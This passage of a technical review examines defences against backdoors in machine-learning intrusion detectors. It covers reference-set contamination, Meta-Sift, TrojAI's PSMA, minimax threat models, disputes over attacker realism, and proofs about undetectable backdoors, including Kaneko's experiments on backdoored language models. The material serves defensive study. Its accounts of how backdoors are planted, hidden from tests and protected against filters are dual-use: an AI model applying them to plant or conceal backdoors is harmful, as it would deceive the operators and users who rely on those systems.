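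Yudin and colleagues found that their filter worked best with a threshold of about 140% to 160% change in the malware logit. They identified this range using curves that include the share of poisoned samples detected, which a real defender can't calculate without the trigger. With only clean samples, the defender can set the threshold for an acceptable false positive rate but won't know how many attacks the filter catches.

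The baseline that Spelter and colleagues use has a similar weakness. They train a second model to imitate the first one's normal behaviour, using data they assume has not been tampered with. If that data contains triggered samples, the second model may learn the backdoor too, and comparing the two models would then show little difference.

### How large a reference set has to be

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that earlier defences typically assume the defender has clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, and notes that clean data may not always be available. For Ariffin's training set of 683,167 flows, 5% would be about 34,000, and an analyst checking one flow per minute would need about 570 hours.

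Many methods need less data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement below 1,000 samples. Bachl and colleagues found that pruning a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, still worked on one dataset after they cut the validation set to 1% of its original size.

However, repairing a model with little clean data can make it less accurate. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, to image classifiers that had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. This loss matters in the worst-case game because the defender may be repairing a model that was never poisoned. On 10,000 flows, a loss of 3.79 points would mean 379 more wrong verdicts.

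More clean data doesn't always help. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested two repair methods on a traffic-sign classifier built on a ready-made image model. Only the last part of the classifier could be retrained, and neither method gave a satisfactory result with any amount of clean data. The paper's explanation is that the backdoor and the legitimate features were too entangled in the part that stayed fixed.

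### When the reference set contains poison

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned samples slip into the reference set. All the tests below used images.

| Method and task | Reference set | Result with a clean set | Poisoned samples | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 100 | 99.95% found | 1 | 3.11% found |
| MNTD, recognises poisoned models | 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | 10 | AUC 0.628 |
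| Neural Cleanse, repairs models | 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 30 | 62.7% attack success |
| I-BAU, repairs models | 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 8 | 81.8% attack success |

Without any repair, the attack success rate was 97.4%, so eight poisoned samples in 1,000 undid most of what I-BAU had achieved. Both repair methods add a suspected trigger to some reference samples and train the model to classify them correctly, so that it stops associating the trigger with the wrong class. Training on the poisoned samples restores that association. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is affected more because it adds the trigger to fewer samples, which the poisoned ones can more easily outweigh.

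A defender who draws the reference set at random from a poisoned training set can easily include this many poisoned samples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a draw of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned sample, and one was enough to disable the frequency detector. A draw of 1,000 would contain ten on average, as many as in the MNTD test.

Poisoned reference samples can also distort a filter's threshold. A filter might give each of 300 reference samples a suspicion score and set its threshold so that 1% of them, or three, lie above it. If five of the samples carry the trigger and have the highest scores, the threshold falls among those five, and many triggered inputs will pass. If the defender allows 5%, or 15 samples, above the threshold, the filter catches all five triggered samples, but it also flags ten of the 295 clean ones, a false positive rate of about 3.4%.

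### TrojAI's test with five poisoned samples

TrojAI also tested a contaminated reference set, using PSMA (permutation symmetric meta analysis), a repair method from the research institute SRI. PSMA is a separate neural network that compares the suspect model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the reference samples and corrects the activity if necessary. SRI trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors.

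| Reference set | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 images of the same kind | 17.8% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 295 of these and 5 poisoned | 25.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| The same mixture, with poisoned references also in PSMA's training | 19.8% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 300 images of another kind | 29.0% | 90.2% | 91.2% |

Five poisoned images, 1.7% of the set, raised the attack success rate by about eight percentage points. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean data didn't change, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning. Training PSMA to handle such contamination removed most of the damage.

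Reference images of another kind did more harm than poisoned ones. Reese and colleagues say PSMA keeps attack success at 20% to 25% with imperfect reference sets, but they report 29% with these images. This is a reason not to calibrate an intrusion detector on whatever clean traffic is easiest to obtain.

PSMA was much more robust than the methods Zeng and colleagues tested, probably in part because it pools information from all its reference samples. In a separate test of whether it correctly rejected triggered inputs, increasing the reference set from ten samples to 300 raised its accuracy only from 87% to 90%. For a method like this, a defender would do better to spend time vetting a few dozen samples than collecting hundreds.

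### Finding a clean subset in poisoned data

If no outside source is available, the defender can try to pick clean samples out of the suspect data. Zeng and colleagues first tested whether people could do this. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each expert 1,000 small images, 10% of which were poisoned.

The experts caught about 92% of the poisoned samples when only the labels were false. When the attacker had changed the image and left the label correct, they missed more than 86%, close to the 90% they would have missed by guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Network flows would probably be harder, because few people can judge a flow from its statistics as easily as anyone can recognize a dog in a picture. Five existing automatic methods did no better overall, and many of their selections contained more poison than a random draw.

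Zeng and colleagues then built their own method, Meta-Sift. It relies on the idea that a model trained on clean samples will make large errors on poisoned ones. Given a dataset S, it looks for a subset B such that a model trained on B does as badly as possible on the rest:

B* = arg max over B of Σ L(θ(B), s), summed over the samples s in S but outside B.

Here θ(B) is the model trained on B, and L is its loss, a measure of its error on one sample. B must contain the same number of samples from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the fraction that is poisoned. Trying every subset would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during a short training run. It repeats this with several models and slightly altered copies of the images, averages each sample's weights and keeps the samples with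 the highest averages.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of the 12 attacks. The frequency detector found 88.5% of one kind of poisoned image when it used a set chosen by Meta-Sift, compared with 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a random one. Larger selections are more likely to include poisoned images. On traffic-sign images, Meta-Sift's precision stayed high for selections of up to about 5% of the data when the attacker had changed only the images.

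These are strong results, but they may not carry over to network traffic. Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned samples are a minority and that they differ noticeably from clean ones. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is less certain because Severi and colleagues' poisoning changed the distribution of connection records very little. Cropping, rotating and blurring also have no obvious equivalent for a flow record. And because the method favours samples that fit well with the rest, it could leave out traffic from rare but legitimate applications. A filter calibrated on such a set would tend to raise false alarms on those applications.

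### Where clean traffic could come from after a compromise

Archived traffic is an obvious source of trusted data if it is older than the poisoning. With out-of-band poisoning, however, the defender doesn't know when the poisoning happened. Investigators may find out when an intruder entered the network, but the poison may have arrived in a dataset the company had been using for years. Using older traffic reduces this risk but increases the effect of drift, since the archive won't contain newer applications.

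New captures from the company's own network are up to date. Yudin and colleagues count such traffic among a detector's trusted sources and treat malicious samples gathered elsewhere as untrusted. But in their own experiments, the trigger appears only in benign training samples. An infected machine on the network could produce such samples, as in the attack that Severi and colleagues study. A safer approach would be to rebuild a few machines from trusted installation files and record only their traffic.

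A company can also generate traffic in an isolated laboratory, where it knows what every machine is doing and can label the flows. But this traffic may not resemble the traffic on its real network. Bachl and colleagues warn that models can learn accidental patterns of the test environment, as happened with the TTL values, and PSMA's results with the wrong kind of images suggest that a mismatch can do serious harm. Public datasets have the same weakness, and someone may have poisoned them.

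The model's supplier could also provide clean samples. Bachl and colleagues recommend that anyone who passes on a random forest include a validation set, so that the recipient can prune it. This helps if the supplier is honest and the poison came from somewhere else. Their method removes branches that no validation sample uses, so a dishonest supplier could protect the backdoor by including a few benign samples with the trigger. The validation set should therefore come from someone who did not help train the model.

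Each source has a different weakness, so it makes sense to combine several and record where each sample came from. The defender can then leave out one source at a time and recalculate the threshold. If the threshold changes sharply, the omitted source either contains triggered samples or covers legitimate traffic that the others lack, and an analyst has to find out which.

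## Why is this called the worst case, and is it?

Before a detector goes into service, its owner can vet the training data, secure the training process and test the finished model. Yudin and colleagues describe a "worst-case setting for a defender" in which all these safeguards have failed and the attacker has finished poisoning the model before the defender begins.

A defence that manages this is useful in milder conditions too. A backdoor attack succeeds if a poisoned model goes into service and the remaining defence then misses the triggered traffic:

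P(success) = P(poisoned model in service) × P(miss | poisoned model in service).

Owners can rarely estimate the chance that a poisoned model gets past vetting, so worst-case planning sets it to 1. If a filter misses 10% of triggered attacks, then at most 10% succeed, however poor the vetting was. If vetting would have stopped half of the poisoned models, the figure is 5%. These figures hold only if the filter works equally well against every attacker. Attackers who get past careful vetting may be more skilful than average, and the filter may miss more of their traffic.

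The earlier safeguards are still worth having. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering of live inputs, ordinary security around the model and continuous monitoring. Not all the safeguards have failed in practice, because most defences need a small, clean reference set that someone must have vetted successfully.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and minimax reasoning

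Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century military cryptography, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies the principle to programs that detect harmful text. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector's details, because developers often publish their code and an intruder can steal what they don't publish. The defender often doesn't know which attack to expect.

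Someone who planted a backdoor already knows a lot about the model. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, this attacker also knows the defender's filter or repair method and its settings. Only something that works like a key can stay secret, such as random noise the defender draws afresh for each input.

Minimax reasoning comes from game theory. For each defence d and attack a, let L(d, a) be the loss, here the share of triggered attacks that get through. The defender finds the largest loss each defence could suffer and picks the defence for which that loss is smallest:

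d* = arg min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)].

With invented figures for two filters and three attacks, the losses might be:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 5% | 40% | 15.7% | 40% |
| Filter B | 15% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

Filter A does better on average, but the minimax choice is filter B, because an attacker who knows that filter A is running will use attack 3. If nobody had thought of attack 3, the same reasoning would have favoured filter A. The "worst case" is therefore only the worst of the attacks that someone has thought to include. *SHERLOC* (2026) similarly argues that defences designed around one fixed set of assumptions about the attacker give limited protection when the real attacker is different.

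A test against a single attack measures L(d, a) for that attack alone. The loss against the best possible attack is at least as large, and it may be much larger.

### When one threat model is worse than another

One threat model is worse than another if it gives the attacker extra options or the defender less to work with, without removing any of the attacker's options or giving the defender anything new. A defence that works in the worse model also works in the milder one, because the attacker can do nothing new there and the defender still has everything the defence needs.

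Listing what the attacker has helps with the comparison. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on learning web-firewall rules from live traffic, mentions two such lists. NIST's covers goals, capabilities and knowledge, and FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) uses five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback on the detector's verdicts, and the ability to alter either real traffic or the features computed from it.

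The table compares four common threat models, assuming the attacker knows equally much in each.

| Threat model | What the attacker can change | What the defender usually keeps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Live inputs | Clean data, code and model | Mildest |
| Partial data poisoning | Live inputs and some training samples | The training data, poison included, and the code | Worse than evasion |
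| Full control of training | Live inputs, data, labels, code and architecture | The finished model and a small clean set | Worse than partial poisoning |
| Direct control of weights | Live inputs and the finished weights | Clean data and code, if the owner trained the model | Depends on who trained the model |

An attacker who can write any weights can produce any model that poisoned data would have produced with the same architecture, which is more than partial data poisoning allows. But an owner who trained the model in-house still has clean data and can retrain it. Both attacker and defender are therefore better off than under partial data poisoning, so neither threat model is worse than the other. If the attacker is the supplier, it controls training as well as the weights, and the buyer has no clean training data.

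The two routes may also need different defences. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) excludes direct changes to weights because finding them requires inspecting the model, and the study monitors only behaviour. Høyheim and colleagues also limit their threat model to backdoors from poisoned data. Good results in such studies are weak evidence that a defence will work on a model whose weights someone has edited.

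Published threat models often also differ in what the attacker knows, which makes them harder to rank. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) study evasion by an attacker who knows the detector's entire design and all its weights. Spelter and colleagues study poisoning by an attacker with limited control over the training data and no direct access to the model's internals. A defence against either attacker may fail against the other, because the poisoning attacker knows less but can change more.

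elShehaby and Matrawy call their threat model intentionally generous to the attacker. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural network and attack, and found that networks with fewer layers and a reduced set of features were harder to fool. If a design resists such a well-informed attacker, they argue, it should be worth even more in realistic conditions. This is sound reasoning about weaker evasion attackers. It doesn't extend to backdoors, because their attacker never touches the training data.

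### What different papers mean by the worst case

In *NNoculation*'s threat model, the buyer of an image classifier receives it from a malicious supplier. The paper ranks this as worse than data poisoning because the supplier controls all of the training and the buyer has a small clean dataset instead of the training data. The buyer does get full access to the model and the live inputs, with no fixed limit on computing time. In the experiments, the supplier still plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data, so the tests cover only part of what the threat model allows.

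In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also claim to study "worst-case conditions from the defender's point of view". Their attacker can poison the training data "without major constraints" but has no direct access to the model. Their defender can see the model's internal activity and has a small clean set. As described, this attacker is weaker than the supplier in *NNoculation*.

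The triggers, however, are harder to detect. Many defences look for one pattern that all triggered inputs share. Ma and colleagues also test dynamic backdoors, whose trigger changes from input to input, and a trigger made for one input doesn't work on another. Their method, Beatrix, detected these with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. They describe dynamic attacks as training the trigger generator and the classifier together, which seems to require more control over training than their written threat model gives the attacker.

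Yudin and colleagues give "worst-case" yet another meaning, that the poisoning is over and the defender missed it. A reader therefore can't rely on the phrase alone to compare results from the three papers.

### Where the 2024 setting is not the worst

In several respects, Yudin and colleagues' tests were easier for the defender than they might have been.

| Element | In the tests | A harsher assumption |
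|---|---|---|
| Attack | A clean-label method published in 2021 | False labels, altered training code or edited weights |
| Trigger | The same pattern each time | A pattern that varies, or works only on certain malware |
| Attacker's use of knowledge about the filter | None | The attacker designs the backdoor around it |
| Malware samples the filter draws on | Trusted | Some mislabelled or poisoned |
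| Logits | Honest | Falsified by the supplier |
| Attacker's access after the poisoning | Ended | The attacker can also poison the reference set or the next update |

The attacker's failure to adapt is probably the most serious of these. The filter adds noise to an input and relies on a triggered sample's logits moving more than those of ordinary traffic. An attacker who knew this would look for a backdoor that noise hardly disturbs. *NNoculation* describes how earlier defences for image classifiers failed in this way. Some assumed that the trigger was small, others that a few dedicated neurons recognised it or that every triggered input ended up in the same class, and attackers who knew the assumption could design a backdoor that broke it.

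Harder attacks were already available. Yudin and colleagues describe Jigsaw, which is harder to detect because its trigger works only on a chosen subset of a class. They didn't test their filter against it. They also used a fair amount of poison, 5% of the benign training samples in the network models and a 2% poisoning rate in the Android ones. Spelter and colleagues succeeded with 0.001%, though they used a different dataset and attack.

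So the 2024 setting is the worst case in timing, but not in the attacker's strength. Even the timing helps the defender in one way. *NNoculation* points out that before deployment a defender has to search a vast space of possible triggers, but after deployment an attacker has to send the model real triggered inputs to use the backdoor, and the defender can collect them.

Choosing the harsher assumption in every row would not make the test more useful. If the supplier can falsify logits and poison the reference set, the defender has almost nothing left to measure. Høyheim and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, even under less extreme conditions. Designers of a defence therefore have to assume some limits on the attacker's power. They should state those limits and explain why a real attacker is likely to have them too.

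### Do such attackers exist?

Apruzzese and colleagues think that much of the research on network detectors assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. In their more realistic scenario, an intruder already controls one or more machines on the network and wants to stay hidden. The training data is normally on a separate, well-protected machine that the compromised ones can't reach. An intruder can produce traffic that the company may later use for retraining, but would have to read the training set to be sure. They conclude that reliable access to training data is "not very realistic".

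They consider a compromised vendor even less realistic, since the intruder would have to break into a security company. They also exclude direct changes to the detector, arguing that an attacker who has taken over the detection system can achieve every goal more simply than by subtly attacking the model.

One published poisoning attack reduced detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. Critics consider it unrealistic because the attacker could read the entire training set, add to it, and knew every feature the detector used. They worry that such papers lead defenders to spend money on improbable threats and neglect likelier ones, or to distrust machine-learning detectors altogether.

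The argument is strongest for a model that a company trains on its own traffic behind its own defences. It is weaker for a model that someone altered before delivery, because that attacker has no access to the running detector and couldn't switch it off. Even an intruder with full access might prefer a backdoor, because staff may notice that a detector has stopped working. And an attacker who sends traffic intended for a future training set doesn't need to be certain that the attack will work, provided that trying takes little effort.

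In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from the mathematically optimised inputs common in research. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

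They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in dollars and none counted human effort. They want threat models to include both, since a real attacker will choose the method that works for the least money and effort. By this standard, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can still be valuable, because such attackers are more common.

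This is good evidence about evasion, but it doesn't settle much about backdoors. Poisoning by false labels needs no gradients, and a phishing page with a working trigger would probably get a confident "benign" verdict, so it wouldn't be among the 9,000 uncertain samples. The researchers also qualify the claim in their title. On a slide near the end of their conference talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

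Conditions that make evasion harder can make poisoning easier. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that outsiders can rarely query a company's detector, let alone see its weights. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors whose models keep changing. But the regular retraining that changes these models also gives a poisoner repeated chances to influence them.

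*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often the conditions for poisoning exist. It reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI, 13.7% of them in cybersecurity.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot access the training data | 71.6% of participants |
| Outsiders can access the training data | 6.6% of participants |
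| Outsiders can access both training data and live inputs, as a backdoor requires | 4.7% of participants |
| The team fine-tunes models from third parties | 48.1% of participants |
| The team uses no third-party models | 24.3% of participants |
| The attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data | 20 of 32 backdoor papers |

The 4.7%, about 13 people, supports the critics, but it counts only access to the final training data. Someone could also tamper with data at its public source, or with a third-party model before the company downloads it, and nearly half the participants use such models. Grosse and colleagues' objection to large shares of altered data applies less to network detectors, where attacks have succeeded in experiments with 1% or less of the data altered. The survey covers many industries, so its percentages are not estimates for intrusion detectors.

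The military reply to the critics comes from Høyheim and colleagues, who mostly work at Norway's defence research establishment. They write that in a military setting "one must assume an advanced adversary". They agree that planting a backdoor in an intrusion detector is difficult, but believe that some attackers are willing and able to do it. Defending against such attackers takes high-quality labelled data. Armed forces have little of it, so they may have to train on outside datasets, which exposes them to poisoning.

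Reese and colleagues base their reply on the supply chain. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see how they were trained. They add that no single organisation can fully vet all the outside data and models it uses. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues partly support this. They rate a compromised vendor as the least likely case but warn that it could expose every company using the vendor's detector.

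Much of the dispute is about expected loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the chance of a successful backdoor attack is one in 1,000 per year and an attack would cost a company $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, barely enough to pay an analyst for a week. For a power-grid operator facing damage of $500 million, it is $500,000 a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, since TrojAI found no such attacks in the wild. But they show why the critics can be right about most companies even if the military researchers are also right about their own employer.

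### Why the defence must also suit a clean model

If backdoors are rare, most owners who prepare for the worst case have a clean model. They pay for the defence all the time, in false alarms or lost accuracy, and usually get nothing in return. Let p be the probability that the model is poisoned, b the benefit of the defence if it is, and h the harm the defence does if it isn't. The defence is worthwhile on average when

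p × b > (1 − p) × h.

With p at 1%, the benefit has to be more than 99 times the harm.

Minimax reasoning based only on attack success does not account for harm to ordinary traffic. A filter that rejected all traffic would be the perfect minimax choice because no triggered attack would get through, but it would make the network unusable. The defender needs to minimise the largest attack success rate while keeping the harm to ordinary traffic below a fixed limit.

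*NNoculation* builds in such a limit. It retrains the suspect model on noisy versions of clean images, as aggressively as it can without losing more accuracy than the user allows. In one example, the user allowed a loss of three percentage points, and accuracy fell from 91.34% to 88.46%. An intrusion detector would need a tighter limit, because if it starts at 99% accuracy, a loss of three points quadruples its errors.

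A defender can also mistake a clean model for a poisoned one. Spelter and colleagues changed one feature at a time and looked for the smallest change that made most attacks pass as benign. Clean models were often very sensitive to some features, and in one example the feature of interest ranked only 21st. A defender who treated every sensitive feature as a trigger would damage a clean model.

Filters can do similar harm, and counting only the attacks they stop would hide it. When Yudin and colleagues tried an earlier filter, DUBIOUS, on botnet traffic, it caught 96% of poisoned samples but had an error rate of 32%, mostly because it misclassified benign traffic as poisoned.

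Repairs are riskier than filters because they change the model itself. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their repair may remove weights the model uses for legitimate traffic, and Reese and colleagues regard removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. An owner who isn't sure the model is poisoned can start with a filter that only records what it would have rejected. If analysts find too many ordinary flows in that record, the owner can adjust the filter before it blocks anything. The owner can likewise test a repaired model by running it alongside the original and having analysts examine the flows on which the two disagree.

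## Can a hidden backdoor always be detected in principle?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors that no test can detect in a reasonable amount of computing time, even if the defender can read all the model's weights. Cryptographers have proved this only for certain networks and certain ways of poisoning them, and a newer result on falsified labels favours the defender.

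### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two training procedures. One is honest. The other produces a model with a backdoor and a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter any input slightly so that the model changes its verdict. A test receives a model from one of the two procedures and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Its advantage is

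advantage = P(alarm | backdoored model) − P(alarm | honest model).

If a test raises an alarm for 70% of backdoored models and 60% of honest ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.1. On an equal mix of both kinds, it is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

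The definition of undetectability depends on what the defender can see. Black-box undetectability assumes the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its verdicts, while white-box undetectability assumes the defender has the complete model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee for the attacker, because a defender with the weights can also run as many queries as time allows.

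Either kind of undetectability implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate on ordinary data as the honest one, because otherwise comparing their accuracy would distinguish them.

### What the 2022 proofs establish

The black-box result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient defender can recognise through queries. Even a defender who reads the whole model can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who captures triggered inputs still can't produce new ones without the key.

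Someone who reads the network's definition could still notice the tampering, because the backdoored model contains extra components that the construction in the proof does not hide.

The white-box constructions also hide the backdoor from someone who can read the model's weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, while the proof for another relies on a conjecture about finding a planted pattern in a random graph. In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An owner could therefore check every sample and every line of the training procedure and still receive a backdoored model, unless somebody also vouched for the randomness.

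An attacker who uses one of these white-box backdoors risks exposing it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that anyone who has seen a single triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input. A defender who captures a triggered input and recognises it therefore learns the trigger, even though inspecting the model could not have revealed it earlier.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept, because practitioners usually go on to train a network's random starting weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) mentions two later results. Another 2026 paper proves a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers, and 2024 work covers a broader class of networks but is far too inefficient to use.

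### Networks that are statistically close

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's own theorem, from July 2026, removes the limit on the defender's computing power. It bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test could have, however long it ran:

distance ≤ C × √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors,

where n is the number of inputs, m is the number of outputs of the first layer, and C is a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The network has to meet three conditions:

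- The first layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse. No later layer can be narrower than the one before it.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as bytes.

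The backdoor is also unusual because it leaves the model's output almost the same instead of flipping the verdict. The attacker knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input with this effect. To get an attack past an intrusion detector this way, the attacker would have to find a benign input that becomes a working attack when the pattern is added, which is much harder than adding a trigger to an existing attack.

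Unlimited computing power helps so little because networks of this type that nobody has tampered with also contain such patterns by chance. If a pattern changes each of 121 inputs by plus or minus one, there are 2^121 candidates, or about 3 × 10^36. Even a defender who searched them all and found such a pattern wouldn't know whether anyone had planted it. The attacker has the advantage of already knowing one without having to search.

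An ordinary intrusion detector breaks the second condition, because it ends in two logits and the layer before them is wider. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided classifiers in their demonstration for this reason, and trained a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. A backdoor in a classifier can still be hard to detect, because the honest and backdoored procedures differ only in how they draw the first layer, and the later layers cannot increase the distance between them. The two therefore remain close for a classifier that meets the other conditions, but the proof that only the attacker can find and use such patterns no longer applies.

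### What the bound means for small detectors

Yudin and colleagues' traffic images have 784 inputs, and the network of Høyheim and colleagues has 121. The table shows the bound for both sizes, assuming that the inputs feed into a fixed random layer with 32 outputs and that C is 1. It also shows the approximate performance of an efficient test that Bogdanov and colleagues analyse, calculated from their normal approximation. The "Correct verdicts" figures are calculated for an equal mix of honest and backdoored models.

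| | 784 inputs | 121 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| √(m/n) with m = 32 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Correct verdicts if this were the exact distance | 60% | 76% |
| Advantage of the known test | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Correct verdicts by the known test | 53% | 57% |

The known test adds up the squares of all first-layer weights. In a backdoored network, the total is lower by about 32 on average. With 121 inputs, the total is around 3,872 and varies between clean networks with a standard deviation of 88, so a difference of 32 is hard to detect. If an owner put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the test, an alarm would raise it to only 1.3%.

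The theorem therefore gives an attacker little assurance that a backdoor in a small detector will stay hidden. If C were 2, the bound at 121 inputs would exceed 1, the highest advantage any test can have, so it would rule out nothing. A much better test than the known one might exist, but the theorem doesn't provide it. With 32 outputs, a network would need 12,800 inputs to bring √(m/n) down to 0.05. A detector that reads long stretches of raw bytes is therefore closer to the input size at which the bound becomes useful than one that reads a few dozen flow statistics.

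Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration network doesn't answer the question either. Its first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and they leave open exactly how far backdoored networks are statistically from honest ones at such sizes. They also suspect that stronger backdoors may escape every efficient test even when the networks are no longer statistically close to honest ones. A standard normality test found nothing suspicious in any row of a backdoored 100-by-30 matrix.

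### Why falsified labels are different

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of its training data. The secret is a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The central lemma shows that successful poisoning teaches the model this rule, and that a defender can learn it the same way:

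1. The attacker collects a sample of inputs, some with the trigger and some without, and labels them according to V.
2. The attacker trains a model on this sample. Nothing else in the training depends on V, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers.
3. If the backdoor works, the model reacts to most triggered inputs and to few others. Let ε₁ be the share of triggered inputs that it fails to react to, and ε₀ the share of untriggered inputs that it reacts to by mistake.
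4. Whether the model reacts to x is then a good guess at V(x). Call this guess h(x). Its error rate is

   P[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁ × P[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × P[V(x) = 0],

   which can't exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.
5. A defender with an equally large sample from the same source, correctly labelled as triggered or untriggered, can run the same training and get an equally good h.

The lemma also works in reverse. If V is too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples, then the model can't learn it from poisoned labels, because the training procedure would then be an efficient method for learning V. A secret key doesn't change this, since it can influence the weights only through the labels.

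For an intrusion detector, the guess in step 4 makes sense only for flows already known to be malicious, because the detector reacts to a trigger with a "benign" verdict, which it also gives to ordinary harmless traffic. In Kaneko's experiments, the model reacts with a fixed phrase that it would hardly ever produce otherwise. The invented detector used earlier missed 80% of attacks with the trigger and 8% of those without it, so ε₁ is 20% and ε₀ is 8%. If half of the malicious sample carries the trigger, the reconstructed rule is wrong on 14% of the sample.

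Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and in the easy case the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. With ten examples, both sides' accuracy was close to chance. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. These results agree with the lemma, but none involved network traffic.

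### Why the lemma leaves out clean-label poisoning

The lemma depends on false labels because they carry the information about the trigger. Two similar malicious flows receive different labels when only one contains the trigger. Correct labels carry no information about V, so in clean-label poisoning the model learns about the trigger from the attacker's choice of which benign samples contain it.

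The training sample, in which only benign flows carry the trigger, also differs from the malicious traffic on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. The lemma requires both to come from the same source, because otherwise we can't conclude anything definite about the backdoor's success in use from its success in training. For a similar reason, Kaneko excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key.

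This is a serious gap for intrusion detectors, because Severi and colleagues, *PCAP-Backdoor*, and Yudin and colleagues all relied on clean-label poisoning in their experiments. Although the lemma doesn't guarantee that a defender can reconstruct their triggers, a fixed string of bytes in a payload may be quite easy to recover from a few examples.

### Getting the observations is the hard part

Even for dirty-label poisoning, the defender needs inputs known to carry the trigger. If an attacker had falsified the labels of 0.1% of Ariffin's training set, the defender would need about 683 triggered flows to match that sample. An owner who still has the dataset doesn't know which flows carry the trigger. The detector raises no alert for triggered traffic, so investigators would have to find live attacks by other means, such as evidence on the compromised machines. Most companies would notice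 a problem long before they had hundreds of confirmed examples.

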